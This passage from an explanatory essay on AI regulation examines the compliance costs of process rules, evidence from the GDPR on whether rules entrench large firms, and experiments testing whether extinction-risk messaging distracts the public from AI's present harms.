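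Rules on uses can cost more in total because they apply to many more businesses. Rinehart describes official estimates for California's privacy rules, which require some businesses to assess risks and let customers opt out of certain automated decisions. A risk assessment would cost a business about $6,800 in the first year, but all the assessments together would cost $207 million, and the rules on automated decisions would cost another $835 million. Regulating products rather than research, as LeCun prefers, therefore isn't necessarily cheaper, though it may be right for other reasons.

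Official estimates like these can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a review by US government auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Process rules can also become more burdensome with time. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US agencies must write a statement of environmental effects before they take major actions. This duty doesn't forbid anything, yet O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report which estimated that the average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. A government that adopts a reporting duty because the burden is small should therefore check later that it is still small. Costs can also fall, as they did for President Obama's Clean Power Plan, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

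### Do rules entrench large firms?

LeCun predicts that safety rules will leave AI in the hands of a few companies. No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to test this properly, so the best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Another study,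 cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, found that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store. It estimated that app users lost about a third of the benefit they had been getting from apps, not counting what they gained in privacy.

These findings support LeCun's concern about rules in general. A hospital that is unsure what an AI law requires might similarly choose a large developer with a big legal department. But the GDPR applied to businesses of every size, whereas most frontier laws exempt small developers. Frontier AI was also concentrated before any of these laws existed. The Future Society counted only six companies with models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations in 2023, and estimated that a model like GPT-4 required €457 million. Compliance costs of €1 million won't deter a company that can raise that much.

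Exemptions matter because, in the same estimates, compliance takes a share of the budget 19 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest. A licence that took a year to obtain would favour established firms much more than a reporting duty would, because a new company might run out of money while waiting.

A rule's effect on open models depends on what it requires. A developer that must publish test results can still release its weights, but a duty to control access would amount to a ban on open release, because a developer can't limit who uses a model once its weights are public. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would make companies stop releasing open models, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so their prediction was never tested.

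### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think early action has another drawback, because warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms would be.

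The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. Every group rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

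In the second experiment, however, which had 3,000 participants, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The evidence is therefore against a large and reliable distraction effect, but a small one remains possible.

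Campaigners have found that talking about present harms is also more persuasive than warning of catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with 1,063 people that support talking about jobs, relationships and mental health to raise public concern about AI. People who want laws against catastrophe may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

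Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show what happens to legislators' attention, because participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk as serious. A legislature has limited hearings, staff and money, and a committee that spends months on extinction may have no time left for a bill on hiring software. Lobbyists also influence what legislators discuss. California's legislature did work on both kinds of risk at once. In September 2024, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on AI's present risks in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, but nobody knows how many more the legislature would have passed without SB 1047.
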